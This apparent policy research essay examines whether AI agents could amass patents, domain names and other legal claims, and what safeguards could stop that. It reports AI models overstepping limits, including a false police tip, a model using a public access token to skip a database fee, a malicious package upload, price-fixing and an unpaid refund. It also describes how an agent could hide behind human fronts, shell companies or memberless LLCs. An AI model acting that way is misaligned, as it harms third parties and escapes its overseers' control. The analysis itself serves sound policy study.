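The theorems cover only perfect decision-makers in finite worlds that they can fully observe. Their claim about "most" reward functions counts every reassignment of rewards equally, but developers choose rewards on purpose, so some are far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents that care almost as much about the distant future as about the present accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

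### Objections to the argument

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates the question of whether resources would be valuable for an agent to have from whether it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help with most people's plans, but few people try to become one, because trying would take up their lives and probably fail. An agent told to fetch milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to gather resources.

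Gallow tested the second claim by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. In any one-off choice between two actions, those desires are equally likely to favour either one. When the agent has more options or faces a series of choices, he found that it is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, or give it more choices later. He found no bias towards acquiring resources.

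This partly agrees with Turner and colleagues, who also found a tendency to keep options open. But that tendency doesn't determine whether an agent would file a claim. An agent that spends $15 on a domain name can later use it, sell it or let it lapse, while one that keeps the money can buy something else. Neither set of options clearly contains a copy of the other, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to buy. Gallow's first bias is a slight reason to expect it not to, since most speculative names never sell.

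Two other papers dispute different steps of the argument. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support its conclusions about the danger from AI. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent filing patents for its owner would have no general reason to resist when the owner tells it to stop.

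Gallow's assumption that an agent's desires are random is a simplification, as he acknowledges, because training might well leave an agent wanting to do the task it was trained for. This matters more than the theorems do for whether an agent would seek legal claims. An agent told to maximise a company's profits over ten years already has a goal that patents might serve, whereas a patent application would only delay an agent told to translate a manual by Friday.

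### How claims compare with other resources

An agent that did want resources would have some reasons to seek legal claims. Filing is lawful, so the agent needs no stolen passwords, and a monitor looking for break-ins might see only routine paperwork. Claims also last, and the holder can sell them. A patent can run for 20 years, far longer than most AI models stay in service, although that only helps an agent if it or a successor with the same goal is still around.

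But claims are slow to bring in money. Suppose a patent takes two years to earn anything. If an agent values a reward next month at 90% of the same reward now, income arriving in two years counts for 8% of its face value. If the agent values next month's reward at 99%, that income counts for 79%. An agent whose task ends this afternoon has no reason to wait for the income, unless it also cares about what happens after the task.

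Claims are also easy to trace, because most registers record a holder and the fees leave a payment trail. A court can cancel or transfer a claim without finding the computer the agent runs on. Money and computing time are quicker to use, and an agent with money can buy claims at any time but would need luck to sell them. An agent with a general drive to acquire resources would therefore probably seek money or computing power first. Claims make more sense for an agent that needs to keep a particular rival out or can plan years ahead.

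### What agents have done with resources

In Vending-Bench, a test that the company Andon Labs published in 2025, an AI model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with cash and goods worth about $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. The results were erratic. In one run the model treated the business as closed and, when the daily fee continued, tried to report it to the FBI as a financial crime.

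Newer models are much better at making money. In a year-long version of the test in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000. It had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it promised a customer a refund that it never paid. In a variant with rival machines, it arranged to fix prices.

A trial with a real shop, called Project Vend, went less well. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in its office for about a month, and the store's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The model did not take up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, handed out discount codes and sold metal cubes at a loss. Anthropic had told it to make a profit, so any general drive it had to accumulate was weaker than its readiness to please customers.

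GovSim, a 2024 experiment, tested how agents share a commons. In its fishing version, five agents take fish from a lake that holds 100 tons, and the remaining fish double each month, up to that limit. Each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Most of the 15 models tested fished the lake empty, and even the best kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to each other, as people did in Ostrom's experiments. The paper attributes much of the failure to poor reasoning about long-term effects, which is a different problem from hoarding. Current models reason much better than those of 2024.

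None of these experiments gave the agents a register where they could file claims. The two vending tests and the shop also gave the agents a commercial goal, so they are evidence of how well agents pursue profit when asked to, but provide little evidence of how agents behave without such a request.

### The Philadelphia police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the closest real case to an agent making an unrequested official filing. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page did not describe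 a suspect. It submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a second case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before the last step.

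The tip was not an attempt to gain resources, since it gave the model no right, money or influence. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The case fits delegated filing, in which an owner sets a loose task and the agent does something the owner did not foresee. An anonymous tip form is also much easier to misuse than a register. The same model would have had to break the rule against purchases to buy a domain name, for example.

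Still, the delay should worry anyone who relies on developers to notice stray filings. In 72 days, an agent with a working payment method could have bought thousands of domain names or set thousands of priority dates.

Most of the other actions in the report came from what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction that blocks its task instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. The model did acquire a resource this way, but the data was for a researcher's statistics project, and the model's use of it did not keep anyone else out.

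In an earlier cybersecurity incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry and tried to obtain funds for a phone number, according to Android Authority. The attempt to get money looks like the closest example of instrumental resource-seeking in these disclosures, but it was a step towards a task that people had set. Anthropic describes the broader pattern in these incidents as recklessness, a willingness to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task."

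No agent in these incidents or experiments filed claims in bulk on its own initiative, so the idea that one would remains a hypothesis. But the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that agents never file for themselves, because developers report what their monitoring catches, and a register entry rarely shows who chose to make it.

### How an agent might hold a claim

Only a legal person can own property. Legal persons include humans, companies and governments, and they can also sign contracts, sue and be sued. No US state or major patent office treats an AI system as a legal person. If somebody listed an AI model as the owner of a trademark, the trademark office could refuse or cancel the registration because the model can't legally own it.

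An agent might still control a claim that somebody else owns. Each way of arranging this depends on other people to a different degree.

| Arrangement | Legal owner | Main weakness for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human front | The person whose name is on the register | The person can sell the claims and keep the money |
| Ordinary company | The company | Its human owners can overrule the agent or close the company |
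| Company with no members | The company | A court may treat it as dissolved |

An agent might be able to use a person as a front to hold its claims for a while. Suppose it pays someone $500 a month to hold domain names worth $20,000. That person could sell the names tomorrow, and would gain by waiting only if the payments seemed likely to continue for more than 40 months. The agent couldn't sue to recover the names, because it has no standing in court. So a front is most reliable when the claims are worth little, or when the person doesn't know what they are worth.

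A company is a better owner because it doesn't die, and its agreements are enforceable. US law is particularly flexible about limited liability companies (LLCs). An LLC's owners, called members, write an operating agreement that sets out how the company makes decisions. The agreement could require the company to do whatever a certain program decides, but the members can change it.

In articles from 2014 and 2015, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a way for an LLC to operate without members. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member. The operating agreement ties the company's actions to the output of a program. The member then withdraws, and the company continues without one. The program now controls a legal person that can own patents, hire lawyers and sign contracts, though the program is not a legal person itself.

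Most LLC statutes seem to prevent this. The model law that many states follow dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern proposes setting up two companies and making each the sole member of the other, so that both always have a member. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that legislators assumed people would stand behind a company when they wrote these laws, and that courts would not read them in a way that gives software legal personality. Bayern relies on the wording of statutes and not on a ruling, so it's hard to know which side a judge would take.

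Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, was more worried than Scherer. He argued in 2018 that companies controlled by algorithms were already possible, and that US states would be slow to ban them because the states compete for company registrations and the fees they bring. States also generally recognise companies formed elsewhere, so one permissive state might be enough, just as one willing government is enough for a satellite filing.

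Even Bayern's arrangement needs a human to form the company, fund it and leave. The company must also name an individual as the responsible party to get the US tax number that banks usually ask for. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a federal duty to report who ultimately owns or controls them, which makes it easier to hide who or what is behind one.

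An agent with its own digital-currency wallet could skip some of this for domain names, since at least one registrar takes payment from agents that have no customer account. The agent would then control names that have no clear legal owner. But registrars' contracts require accurate details about the holder, and a registrar can suspend a name registered with false details.

### Laws for and against AI property

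Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 ruled out legal personhood for AI, which no AI had obtained. As introduced in 2025, Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from owning property, including intellectual property, and stop them from serving as company officers, directors or managers. Missouri legislators introduced a similar bill the same year, and a bill for Oklahoma's 2026 session also proposed to deny AI personhood.

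Bans on ownership by AI mostly restate existing law. Ohio's ban on AI managers would do more, because it would apply to an LLC that handed its decisions to a program. But the law of the state where a company was formed usually governs how it is run, so the ban might not apply to companies formed elsewhere.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, by contrast, propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that advanced AI systems with goals of their own should be able to hold property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. They mainly want to avoid conflict. If people can switch off an AI system or take whatever it has at any time, the system has little to lose by striking first, and people who expect this have a reason to strike even earlier.

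Enforceable rights give both sides something to lose. Suppose a sudden attack would gain the AI system 20, while trade with humans is worth 3 a year to it. If trade is likely to last ten years, it is worth 30 and the system does better by keeping the peace, but if it is likely to last only five, it is worth 15 and the system does better by attacking. The argument depends on both sides expecting trade to last, and on neither being strong enough to take everything at little risk.

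An AI system with property rights could file under its own name, which would remove the legal obstacles to enclosure, but officials could then count its claims, tax them and hold it liable for false statements. Under the present rule, an agent that wants claims has to use somebody else's name, so the register will show an ordinary person or company. Salib and Goldstein's proposal also concerns future systems with stable goals and a reason to bargain, so it applies less well to an agent that files a form only because its instructions didn't forbid it.

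### Why a patent needs a human inventor

Patents present another obstacle because an application must name a human inventor, even if a company owns the application. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this rule in many countries by naming his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of a food container and an emergency light. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US appeals court for patent cases ruled against him because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

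Most other countries reached the same result. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an inventor must be a person, and that owning the machine did not entitle Thaler to patents on what it produced. Australia's courts accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021 but reversed that decision the next year. South Africa granted the patent in 2021, but its patent office checks only whether the paperwork is in order.

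The five largest patent offices, which receive about 85% of the world's applications, all require a human inventor, but how much that human has to contribute is still an open question. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) is therefore too broad when it claims that no jurisdiction has fully resolved who owns what AI agents produce, or whether patents can protect it.

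In 2024, Germany's highest civil court applied a low standard for human inventorship when it accepted an application that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. US law requires conception, the definite idea of the complete invention in a person's mind. In November 2025, the USPTO withdrew its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions, which had used the standards for joint inventors to determine whether a person contributed significantly. Under the new guidance, AI is a tool, like laboratory equipment, and the only test is whether a human conceived the invention. The guidance gives little help with the hardest case, in which a model produces a complete design and a person reads it, understands it and decides it is good.

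Patent offices can easily enforce the rule against applicants who tell the truth. Every office that rejected DABUS knew an AI system was the inventor because Thaler had named it on the form. If he had named himself instead, an examiner would have had little reason to doubt him. The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors unless something suggests otherwise.

Software that detects machine-written text would do little to show that a machine came up with an invention, because applicants may use AI to write up their own ideas. An examiner might notice one person's name on 300 unrelated applications, but an agent could spread them over 100 people. A record of the prompts and drafts would be better evidence, but the applicant keeps it and the office doesn't normally ask to see it.

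In the United States, a person who signs a wilfully false patent declaration can be fined or imprisoned for up to five years. An owner can usually correct a patent that names the wrong human, but if no human conceived the invention, there is no correct name to substitute and the patent is invalid. The lack of a human inventor mostly comes to light in court, and few patents are litigated.

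## How far a stock of claims gives power

An AI agent that got past the rules on ownership and inventorship would still have only entries in a register. An entry gives its holder power when someone else wants what it covers and has to pay the holder or go without.

### From a claim to a payment

Domain names take the fewest steps to turn into power. Registering a name already keeps everyone else off it, so a squatter only has to wait for an offer. A patent owner has to do much more, and needs other people's help for most of it.

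| Step | Who has to cooperate | Where somebody could stop an AI holder |
|---|---|---|
| Find a company that uses the invention | Nobody, if information about its products is public | Almost nowhere |
| Demand payment | A recipient who takes the demand seriously | The recipient ignores it, or a regulator punishes false threats |
| Sue | A legal owner, a lawyer and a court | No lawyer takes the case, or the judge asks who controls the owner |
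| Survive a validity challenge | The named inventors, and usually experts | An inventor cannot explain the invention, or the patent office or a court cancels the patent |
| Collect | The defendant and a bank, or court officers if the defendant won't pay | The bank closes the account, or the human owner keeps the money |

AI helps most with finding possible infringers, because an agent could compare thousands of product manuals with its patent claims. It could also send letters demanding payment, but letters alone seem to earn little. *Patent Assertion Entity Activity* (2016), a study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), found no firm that made money from mass letters without suing. Its sample favoured firms with many patents or lawsuits, so it could have missed firms that only send letters. One such firm, MPHJ, threatened small businesses with imminent lawsuits and never filed any. The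 FTC accused it of deception, and a settlement barred MPHJ and its law firm from making such threats again.

A company can't represent itself in a US federal court, so it needs a licensed lawyer to sue, and the judge can punish that lawyer for bringing a baseless case. A patent owner that sues usually gets money at best. None of the firms in the FTC's study reported winning a permanent injunction, so they could charge for a technology but not stop others from using it.

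Trademark owners who use their marks are more likely to get an injunction, because the 2020 Act that created the new cancellation procedures also requires US courts to presume irreparable harm. The ITU cannot force a satellite operator off a frequency, so the claimant's government has to complain and the operator's government has to comply.

### What bulk holders have earned

Patent assertion firms buy patents from others and make money by licensing them or suing, without selling products. They are the closest human equivalent to an agent with a large stock of claims. The FTC compelled 22 of them to answer questions and collected confidential records for January 2009 to September 2014. They had earned about $4 billion from licences, in two quite different ways.

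| | Litigation firms | Portfolio firms |
|---|---|---|
| Typical licence | Often fewer than ten patents | Often hundreds or thousands of patents |
| Share of lawsuits | 96% | 4% |
| Licence revenue | About $800 million | About $3.2 billion |
| Average revenue per paying licence | About $370,000 | About $15 million |
| Licences that followed a lawsuit | 93% | 29% |
| Share of their patents that they took to court | 19% | 0.9% |

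The portfolio firms earned four times as much as the litigation firms with far fewer lawsuits, but they had raised money from investors to buy patents that other companies had developed. The litigation firms had little capital and paid the previous owners from future income. An agent with cheap, untested patents would look more like a litigation firm.

About 77% of the litigation firms' licences brought in less than $300,000, the lowest estimate of a defendant's costs in the early stages of a lawsuit. The FTC considered this consistent with nuisance suits, in which defendants pay to avoid legal costs. The Heritage Foundation's *The FTC's PAE Study Recommendations* objects that the benchmark comes from a single survey and that the FTC ignored legitimate reasons for small settlements. A company that sells few infringing products should pay little. But in several of the agreements, the parties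 stated that they had set the price to avoid litigation costs, so the FTC's explanation is right for at least some of the licences.

These firms hardly ever won in court, reporting damages awards in three of 3,895 cases. *How Often Do Non-Practicing Entities Win Patent Suits?* (Allison, Lemley and Schwartz, 2016) examined every US patent suit from 2008 and 2009 that led to a ruling on the merits, and also found that assertion firms "win very few cases." Losing rarely matters, though, because so few cases reach such a ruling. According to RPX's *US Patent Suits Get Resolved on the Merits Just 3%* (2021), that happened in just 3% of cases filed since 2005 and closed before 2020. Plaintiffs dropped 26% of the cases, and around half probably ended in a settlement.

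The 20 companies that filed the most patent suits between 2019 and 2024 brought 2,192 cases over 341 patents, according to the USPTO's *Study of High-Volume Filers and Domestic University-Related Patentees in District Court Litigation* (2025). These cases lasted about six months on average. One of the companies, Torus Ventures, sued 85 times over a single patent. Challengers asked the USPTO's appeal board to review the 20 companies' patents 162 times, but 158 of those petitions concerned three of the companies. The other 17 filed roughly 1,800 cases and faced four petitions. Defendants in those cases evidently found it cheaper to settle than to petition, or the plaintiff gave up before a petition was worthwhile.

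US plaintiffs filed 4,547 patent suits in 2025, the most in a decade and nearly a fifth more than in 2024, according to Global Legal Post's *US district court patent filings hit 10-year high in 2025* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, patent owners that make no products filed 650 of 1,166 cases, according to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026). A few plaintiffs win large sums. LexisNexis' *Lex Machina Releases 2025 Patent Litigation Report* (2025) counts more than $4.3 billion in damages from just over 90 cases in 2024, an average of around $48 million per case.

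A weak patent's chance of surviving depends partly on who runs the USPTO. In the first quarter of 2026, the office agreed to only 24.6% of requests to review patents whose owners make no products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sharp Drop in Patent Challenges Shows Shift From Volume to Value*. The share rose to 58.7% in the third quarter, but the office decided only 63 requests, granting 37, because most challengers had stopped asking. Many turned to reexamination, a cheaper procedure handled by USPTO examiners, and the office still grants more than four out of five of those requests. Even so, Unified Patents reports that total challenges in the first nine months of 2026 fell 27% from a year earlier. Unified Patents has an interest in easier challenges because its member companies want to get rid of such patents, but its counts come from public records.

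### What $10 million would buy

The table shows what might happen if an agent controlled a small US company with $10 million and spent the money on domain names and patents in January 2027. The 40% grant rate, the lawyers' 40% share and the cost of human time are guesses.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Register names | $15 each for one year | 100,000 names for $1.5 million |
| Sell names | 2% sell, at $1,000 each | $2.0 million income |
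| File patent applications | $750 for an AI draft and small-entity fees; $1,250 for about three hours of an attorney's time | 3,000 applications for $6.0 million |
| Pay human inventors | Two hours per application, at about $140 an hour | $0.85 million |
| Obtain patents | 40% of applications succeed | 1,200 patents |
| Keep them | $1,376 each, for the issue fee and first renewal | $1.65 million |
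| Find users | 1% cover a product worth suing over | 12 patents |
| Survive challenges | Two of the 12 fall | 10 patents |
| Sue | Six suits per patent, at $214,000 each | $12.8 million income |
| Pay trial lawyers | They keep 40% | $7.7 million left |

The company spends $10 million and takes in about $9.7 million. The domain names could bring in money within weeks, but if a patent takes two and a half years to obtain and a lawsuit another six months, the first settlement comes around the end of 2029. For about $180,000, the agent could get faster examination of its 100 best applications (the USPTO charges small entities $1,806 each) and perhaps be in court in 2028.

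If the last settlements came in at the end of 2031, the same $10 million invested in government bonds at 4% would have earned about $2.2 million by then. The agent could do slightly better than the table shows by renewing only its useful patents, which would save about $1 million.

The 1% figure is based on data from Patexia, which analyses patent litigation and counted 17,811 different patents in US suits over the five years to June 2025. If the United States grants about 320,000 patents a year, that is 1.1% of five years' grants. The number of suits per patent comes from the 20 companies in the USPTO's study. The $214,000 figure is the litigation firms' total revenue in the FTC's study divided by their number of cases. Both figures probably overstate what the agent could expect, because those firms chose patents they already expected to be worth suing over.

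This share affects the result most, because it is so uncertain.

| Patents that cover a product worth suing over | Lawsuits | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30 | −$4.1 million |
| 1% | 60 | −$0.3 million |
| 5% | 300 | +$30.5 million |

The grant rate matters too, but it can't much more than double, whereas the firms in the FTC's study took anywhere from 0.9% to 19% of their patents to court. To make much money, the agent would have to predict what companies will build, or use continuations to fit its patent claims to products already on sale. It would then attract attention, since only one company in the USPTO's study brought more than 300 suits in six years.

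The scenario also assumes that courts accept the people who spent two hours on each application as its inventors. If they don't, the patent income disappears.

### Why lawful claims could still be dangerous

Lawful filings don't raise suspicion, and no official is responsible for noticing when one party controls a growing share of a register's entries.

Spreading claims over many owners is already normal. The 22 firms in the FTC's study used 327 affiliates that demanded money, sued or sold licences, and another 2,189 entities that only held patents. Litigation firms typically set up a new company for each group of patents they bought. The FTC needed legal compulsion to learn which entities belonged to which firm, even though these were ordinary businesses with no special reason to hide from it.

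Governments have also bound themselves to respect claims. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect patents for at least 20 years from filing. A government that cancelled claims in bulk would hurt honest owners too, and might have to compensate them. It would probably wait for proof that an AI system controlled the claims, and gathering that proof could take years.

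The holder of a legal claim depends on the state for everything it gets from that claim. If a court cancels a patent, the patent becomes worthless everywhere that court has authority, unlike a stolen copy of a program, which still works after a court rules against the thief. The US government can already use any patented invention without permission, leaving the owner to sue for compensation, and during the First World War it seized German-owned patents outright. An agent also has to expose its claims to scrutiny to earn anything from them, because every lawsuit discloses the owner's name, the patent and the inventors to an opponent with good reason to investigate them.

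An agent able to draft 3,000 good patent applications could also earn money much sooner by selling its work.

### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize it. People influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems need their work, taxes and cooperation. If AI replaces those contributions, the influence that comes from them weakens. Each company or government may have a good reason to hand tasks to AI, and those that refuse may lose out to competitors. The paper compares the result to states funded by oil, which need little tax from their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them.

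Enclosure could be a small part of the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The US Patent and Trademark Office is funded by user fees, so if companies run by AI agents paid most of them, the office would have a reason to accommodate those companies. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that law could become too complex for people to use without AI, and a register in which AI systems write, examine and contest the claims would be an example. All of this could happen without any agent having aims of its own, if firms told their agents to protect the business.

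However, the sums are tiny compared with the whole economy. The FTC's 22 firms earned about $0.7 billion a year, or one dollar in every 23,000 of US output at the time. Wages and other payments for labour make up around 60% of output, so AI that replaced workers would move more than ten thousand times as much money. Ownership may also not be enough to keep power in a fast-changing economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that England's landed aristocracy, for whom Parliament had enclosed land, lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position.

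In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the whole argument for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička thinks people would notice what was happening, organise and fight back. The history of registers mostly supports this. ICANN ended domain tasting with a fee, Congress replaced the licence lotteries with auctions, and the USPTO threw out 52,000 trademark filings at once. Patent holders would face powerful opponents too, since 25 companies paid 69% of the royalties in the FTC's study. But the responses often took years, and all of them came from people. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people may have less power to respond in future, and past successes can't rule that out.

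### Profit, paralysis and catastrophe

Private profit is the most likely result of bulk filing with AI. People already make money from weak patents and squatted names, and an agent working for a business could do the same. The $10 million scenario suggests that volume alone earns little, but that an agent unusually good at choosing what to claim could earn tens of millions of dollars. That would make its owner rich, but no more powerful than many existing companies.

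A flood of claims could plausibly paralyze a register, even if nobody intended this or gained from it. In patents, the procedures for removing bad claims may fail before examination does. At the end of September 2026 the USPTO had 1,354 reexaminations open, and it had closed 166 in the previous three months. At that rate it would need two years to clear them even if no more arrived. Unified Patents counted 52 examiners active on these cases, down from about 70 in 2023 and 2024. If AI-written patents led to another thousand requests, weak patents could stay in force for years. That would seriously harm small companies, but a government could repair the damage with more staff, higher fees or a new rule.

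Power counts as catastrophic here if a government could no longer take it back and many people depended on what its holder controlled. Claims alone are very unlikely to give anyone that much power. An agent seeking $100 billion a year, roughly the defence budget of a large European country, would have to file about 470,000 lawsuits a year if each brought in $214,000. That is over 100 times the number that all US patent owners filed in 2025. Courts would stop hearing the cases or legislators would change the law long before the agent filed that many. This judgement would change if AI systems already ran the courts, the banks and the police, though whoever controlled those systems would have little need for patents.

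A more realistic danger is that claims add to the power of a company that is already strong. Such a company has money, lawyers, employees who can testify as inventors, and competing products that improve its chance of an injunction. If its AI systems also produced valuable inventions much faster than anyone else's, it could patent the best methods across whole industries and keep rivals out for up to 20 years. Those patents would be hard to cancel because they would be legally sound. Competition law and compulsory licences could limit the damage, but only if the government was willing to confront the company.

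A state whose agents filed the claims would be harder to restrain, because it controls its own courts and registers. It could enforce its companies' patents at home and refuse to enforce foreign ones. Abroad, it would depend on other governments, which could cancel its claims or respond in the same way. Satellite spectrum is the main exception, because a state can file for itself and no court has authority over the ITU's members. Even there, the state would have to meet the launch deadlines, and a state able to launch 100,000 satellites would be powerful even without the filing.

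## Safeguards that would stop automated enclosure

Bulk filing is profitable when a claim's value times its chance of surviving exceeds the cost of drafting, filing and maintaining it. A safeguard can lower the claim's value or its chance of surviving, raise one of the three costs, or limit how many claims one party can file. It will also affect honest applicants, most of whom file only a few claims.

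An AI agent can get around many rules by pretending to be many applicants. A rule that applies to each claimant therefore works only if creating another claimant is expensive, while a rule that applies to each claim works equally well whether one company files a thousand claims or a hundred companies file ten each. The examples below assume a new company costs $200 to set up.

### Making bulk filing more expensive

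Raising the filing fee for everyone is the simplest safeguard, but it hurts small inventors most. An extra $1,000 on every US patent application would add $1 million to the cost of filing a thousand AI-drafted applications, but it would also more than double the $730 that a small business pays to file one. For this reason, Villasenor rejects a higher fee for provisional applications.

Fees that rise with the number of applications filed would barely affect people who file once or twice. If the USPTO added 1% of the basic small-entity fee for every application the same claimant had already filed that year, the second application would cost $737, the hundredth $1,453 and the thousandth $8,023. Filing all thousand would cost about $4.4 million in fees instead of $730,000. If each application had a 20% chance of success, the thousandth would be worth filing only for a patent worth more than about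 $41,600, compared with $5,100 for the first.

But a speculator could split a thousand applications evenly among a hundred shell companies and pay only $763,000 in fees, plus $20,000 to set up the companies. A manufacturer that filed a thousand genuine inventions under its own name would pay more than five times as much. Rising fees therefore work only if the office can tell which companies belong together.

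A refundable deposit doesn't have this weakness. The table below shows the effect of a $2,000 deposit that the office returns if it grants the patent. It uses small-entity fees and the same upkeep costs as before.

| | Chance of success | Lowest patent value worth filing for, no deposit | With a $2,000 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft | 20% | $5,100 | $13,100 |
| Attorney's draft | 70% | $16,700 | $17,600 |

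The deposit more than doubles the threshold for the AI filer but raises it by only 5% for the applicant with an attorney, because that applicant expects to get the money back. Splitting the applications between companies doesn't help, since each application needs its own deposit. The main drawback is for small inventors, who would have to find $2,000 and might wait two or three years to get it back. Some would lose it because an examiner found an obscure document they had missed. An office could also refund applicants who withdrew before examination, but then a speculator could hold a pending application for years and lose only the interest on the deposit.

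Deposits would suit satellites even better. A deposit of 1,000 Swiss francs per satellite, returned after launch, would tie up 193 million francs for China's two CTC networks. At 4% interest, that would cost about 7.7 million francs a year. A company planning 300 satellites would deposit 300,000 francs. A government could still ask for far more satellites than it expected to launch, but it would lose money on each one it didn't launch.

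An auction reduces the profit from a claim by making the winner pay roughly what the next-highest bidder thinks it is worth. A bidder without the money to win gains nothing by using several names, which is why auctions replaced the American licence lotteries. However, the seller has to be able to list what is for sale before the bidding starts, as the FCC does with frequencies. A patent office can't do this for inventions that nobody has made yet.

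Auctions also determine only the first owner of a claim. Posner and Weyl (2017), in *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, point out that the United States took nearly a decade to start moving badly used spectrum to new owners, because existing licence holders could refuse to sell. They cite research suggesting that private equity firms bought up licences to raise the price the government would have to pay for them. An AI agent with enough money could also buy up claims to raise their price.

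### A tax on the holder's own valuation

Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist, want to weaken an owner's power to refuse a sale. They build on a 1965 proposal by the economist Arnold Harberger. The holder of an asset declares its value, pays a yearly percentage of that value in tax, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Holders who declare too much pay more tax, while those who declare too little risk having to sell cheaply. According to *A Harberger Tax on Patents*, Danish kings used this method for centuries on ships passing through their strait. Captains declared the value of their cargo and paid tax on it, and the king could buy the cargo at that price.

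Suppose a patent is worth $50,000 to its owner, but a manufacturer would pay up to $200,000 to avoid redesigning a product. Without the tax, the owner can wait for $200,000. With a 5% annual tax on declared value, declaring $200,000 instead of $50,000 costs another $7,500 a year and brings in an extra $150,000 if the patent sells. The higher price is worth declaring only if the chance of a sale that year is above 5%. In general, holding out pays only when the yearly chance of a sale is greater than the tax rate. Posner and Weyl suggest a rate of 5% to 10% a year for most assets.

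A much lower rate would make squatting unprofitable for most domain squatters. In the earlier example, a squatter asking $1,000 for each name made an average of $5 per name, which a 0.5% tax would take entirely. Declaring a lower value wouldn't help the squatter, because the buyer would then pay less too. If an AI agent doubled the chance of a sale to 4%, a 2.5% tax would take all the profit. A bakery that valued its domain name at $5,000 would pay $25 a year at 0.5% or $125 at 2.5%.

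Posner and Weyl favour higher rates because they also want names to move to whoever values them most. Their example is delta.com, which a small internet company, DeltaComm, registered in 1993. Confused airline customers kept visiting its site, but the company and Delta Air Lines couldn't agree on a price. The airline got the name only after DeltaComm had sold it to a financial company and Delta had sued, a process that took four years. Posner and Weyl think the transfer would have taken a minute under the tax.

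The tax would also make weak patents much less useful as threats. If the company in the $10 million scenario declared its 1,200 patents at $20,000 each, it would owe $1.2 million a year at 5%. If it declared them at $500 each, it would owe only $30,000, but a manufacturer that received a demand for $20,000 could buy the patent for $500 instead. The tax raises u and lowers v, and dividing the patents among shell companies changes neither. *A Harberger Tax on Patents* quotes Posner and Weyl's suggestion to combine the tax with longer patent terms to preserve the incentive to invent.

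The forced sale attracts the most criticism. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it "horrific" because a family that undervalued its house could lose it to a stranger. *A Harberger Tax on Patents* also questions starting with houses, but presents patents as more promising. Posner and Weyl reply that owners could have a few months to hand over an asset, or could fix their price in advance and keep the asset for a year or two. They also argue that people already make difficult valuations when they sell a house or plan for retirement, and that small mistakes would cost little.

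Rallo (2018), in *Property is only another name for decentralized creation of knowledge*, objects that the tax penalises people for finding out what an asset is worth. For example, an inventor might spend $10,000 on market research and discover that a patent is worth $1 million. At a tax rate of 5%, the inventor would then owe $50,000 a year, unless they risked declaring a lower value. This is a serious problem for patents, whose value is often unclear for years.

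A small inventor with a $50,000 patent and no sales would owe $2,500 a year, or $42,500 over 17 years, which is nearly three times the current full-rate renewal fees. A large competitor could also force a sale just before the inventor launched a product. Exempting each owner's first few patents would help, but a bulk filer could then claim the exemption for each of its shell companies.

Forced sales also make claims easier to acquire. An AI agent with plenty of money could search the declared values and buy the few patents or names that a competitor needed most. It would then have to declare its own price and pay tax on it, but it might accept a high tax for a year to ruin the competitor's launch. The tax therefore works better against agents that depend on holding many cheap claims than against rich buyers that want a particular one.

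### Limiting how much one claimant can file

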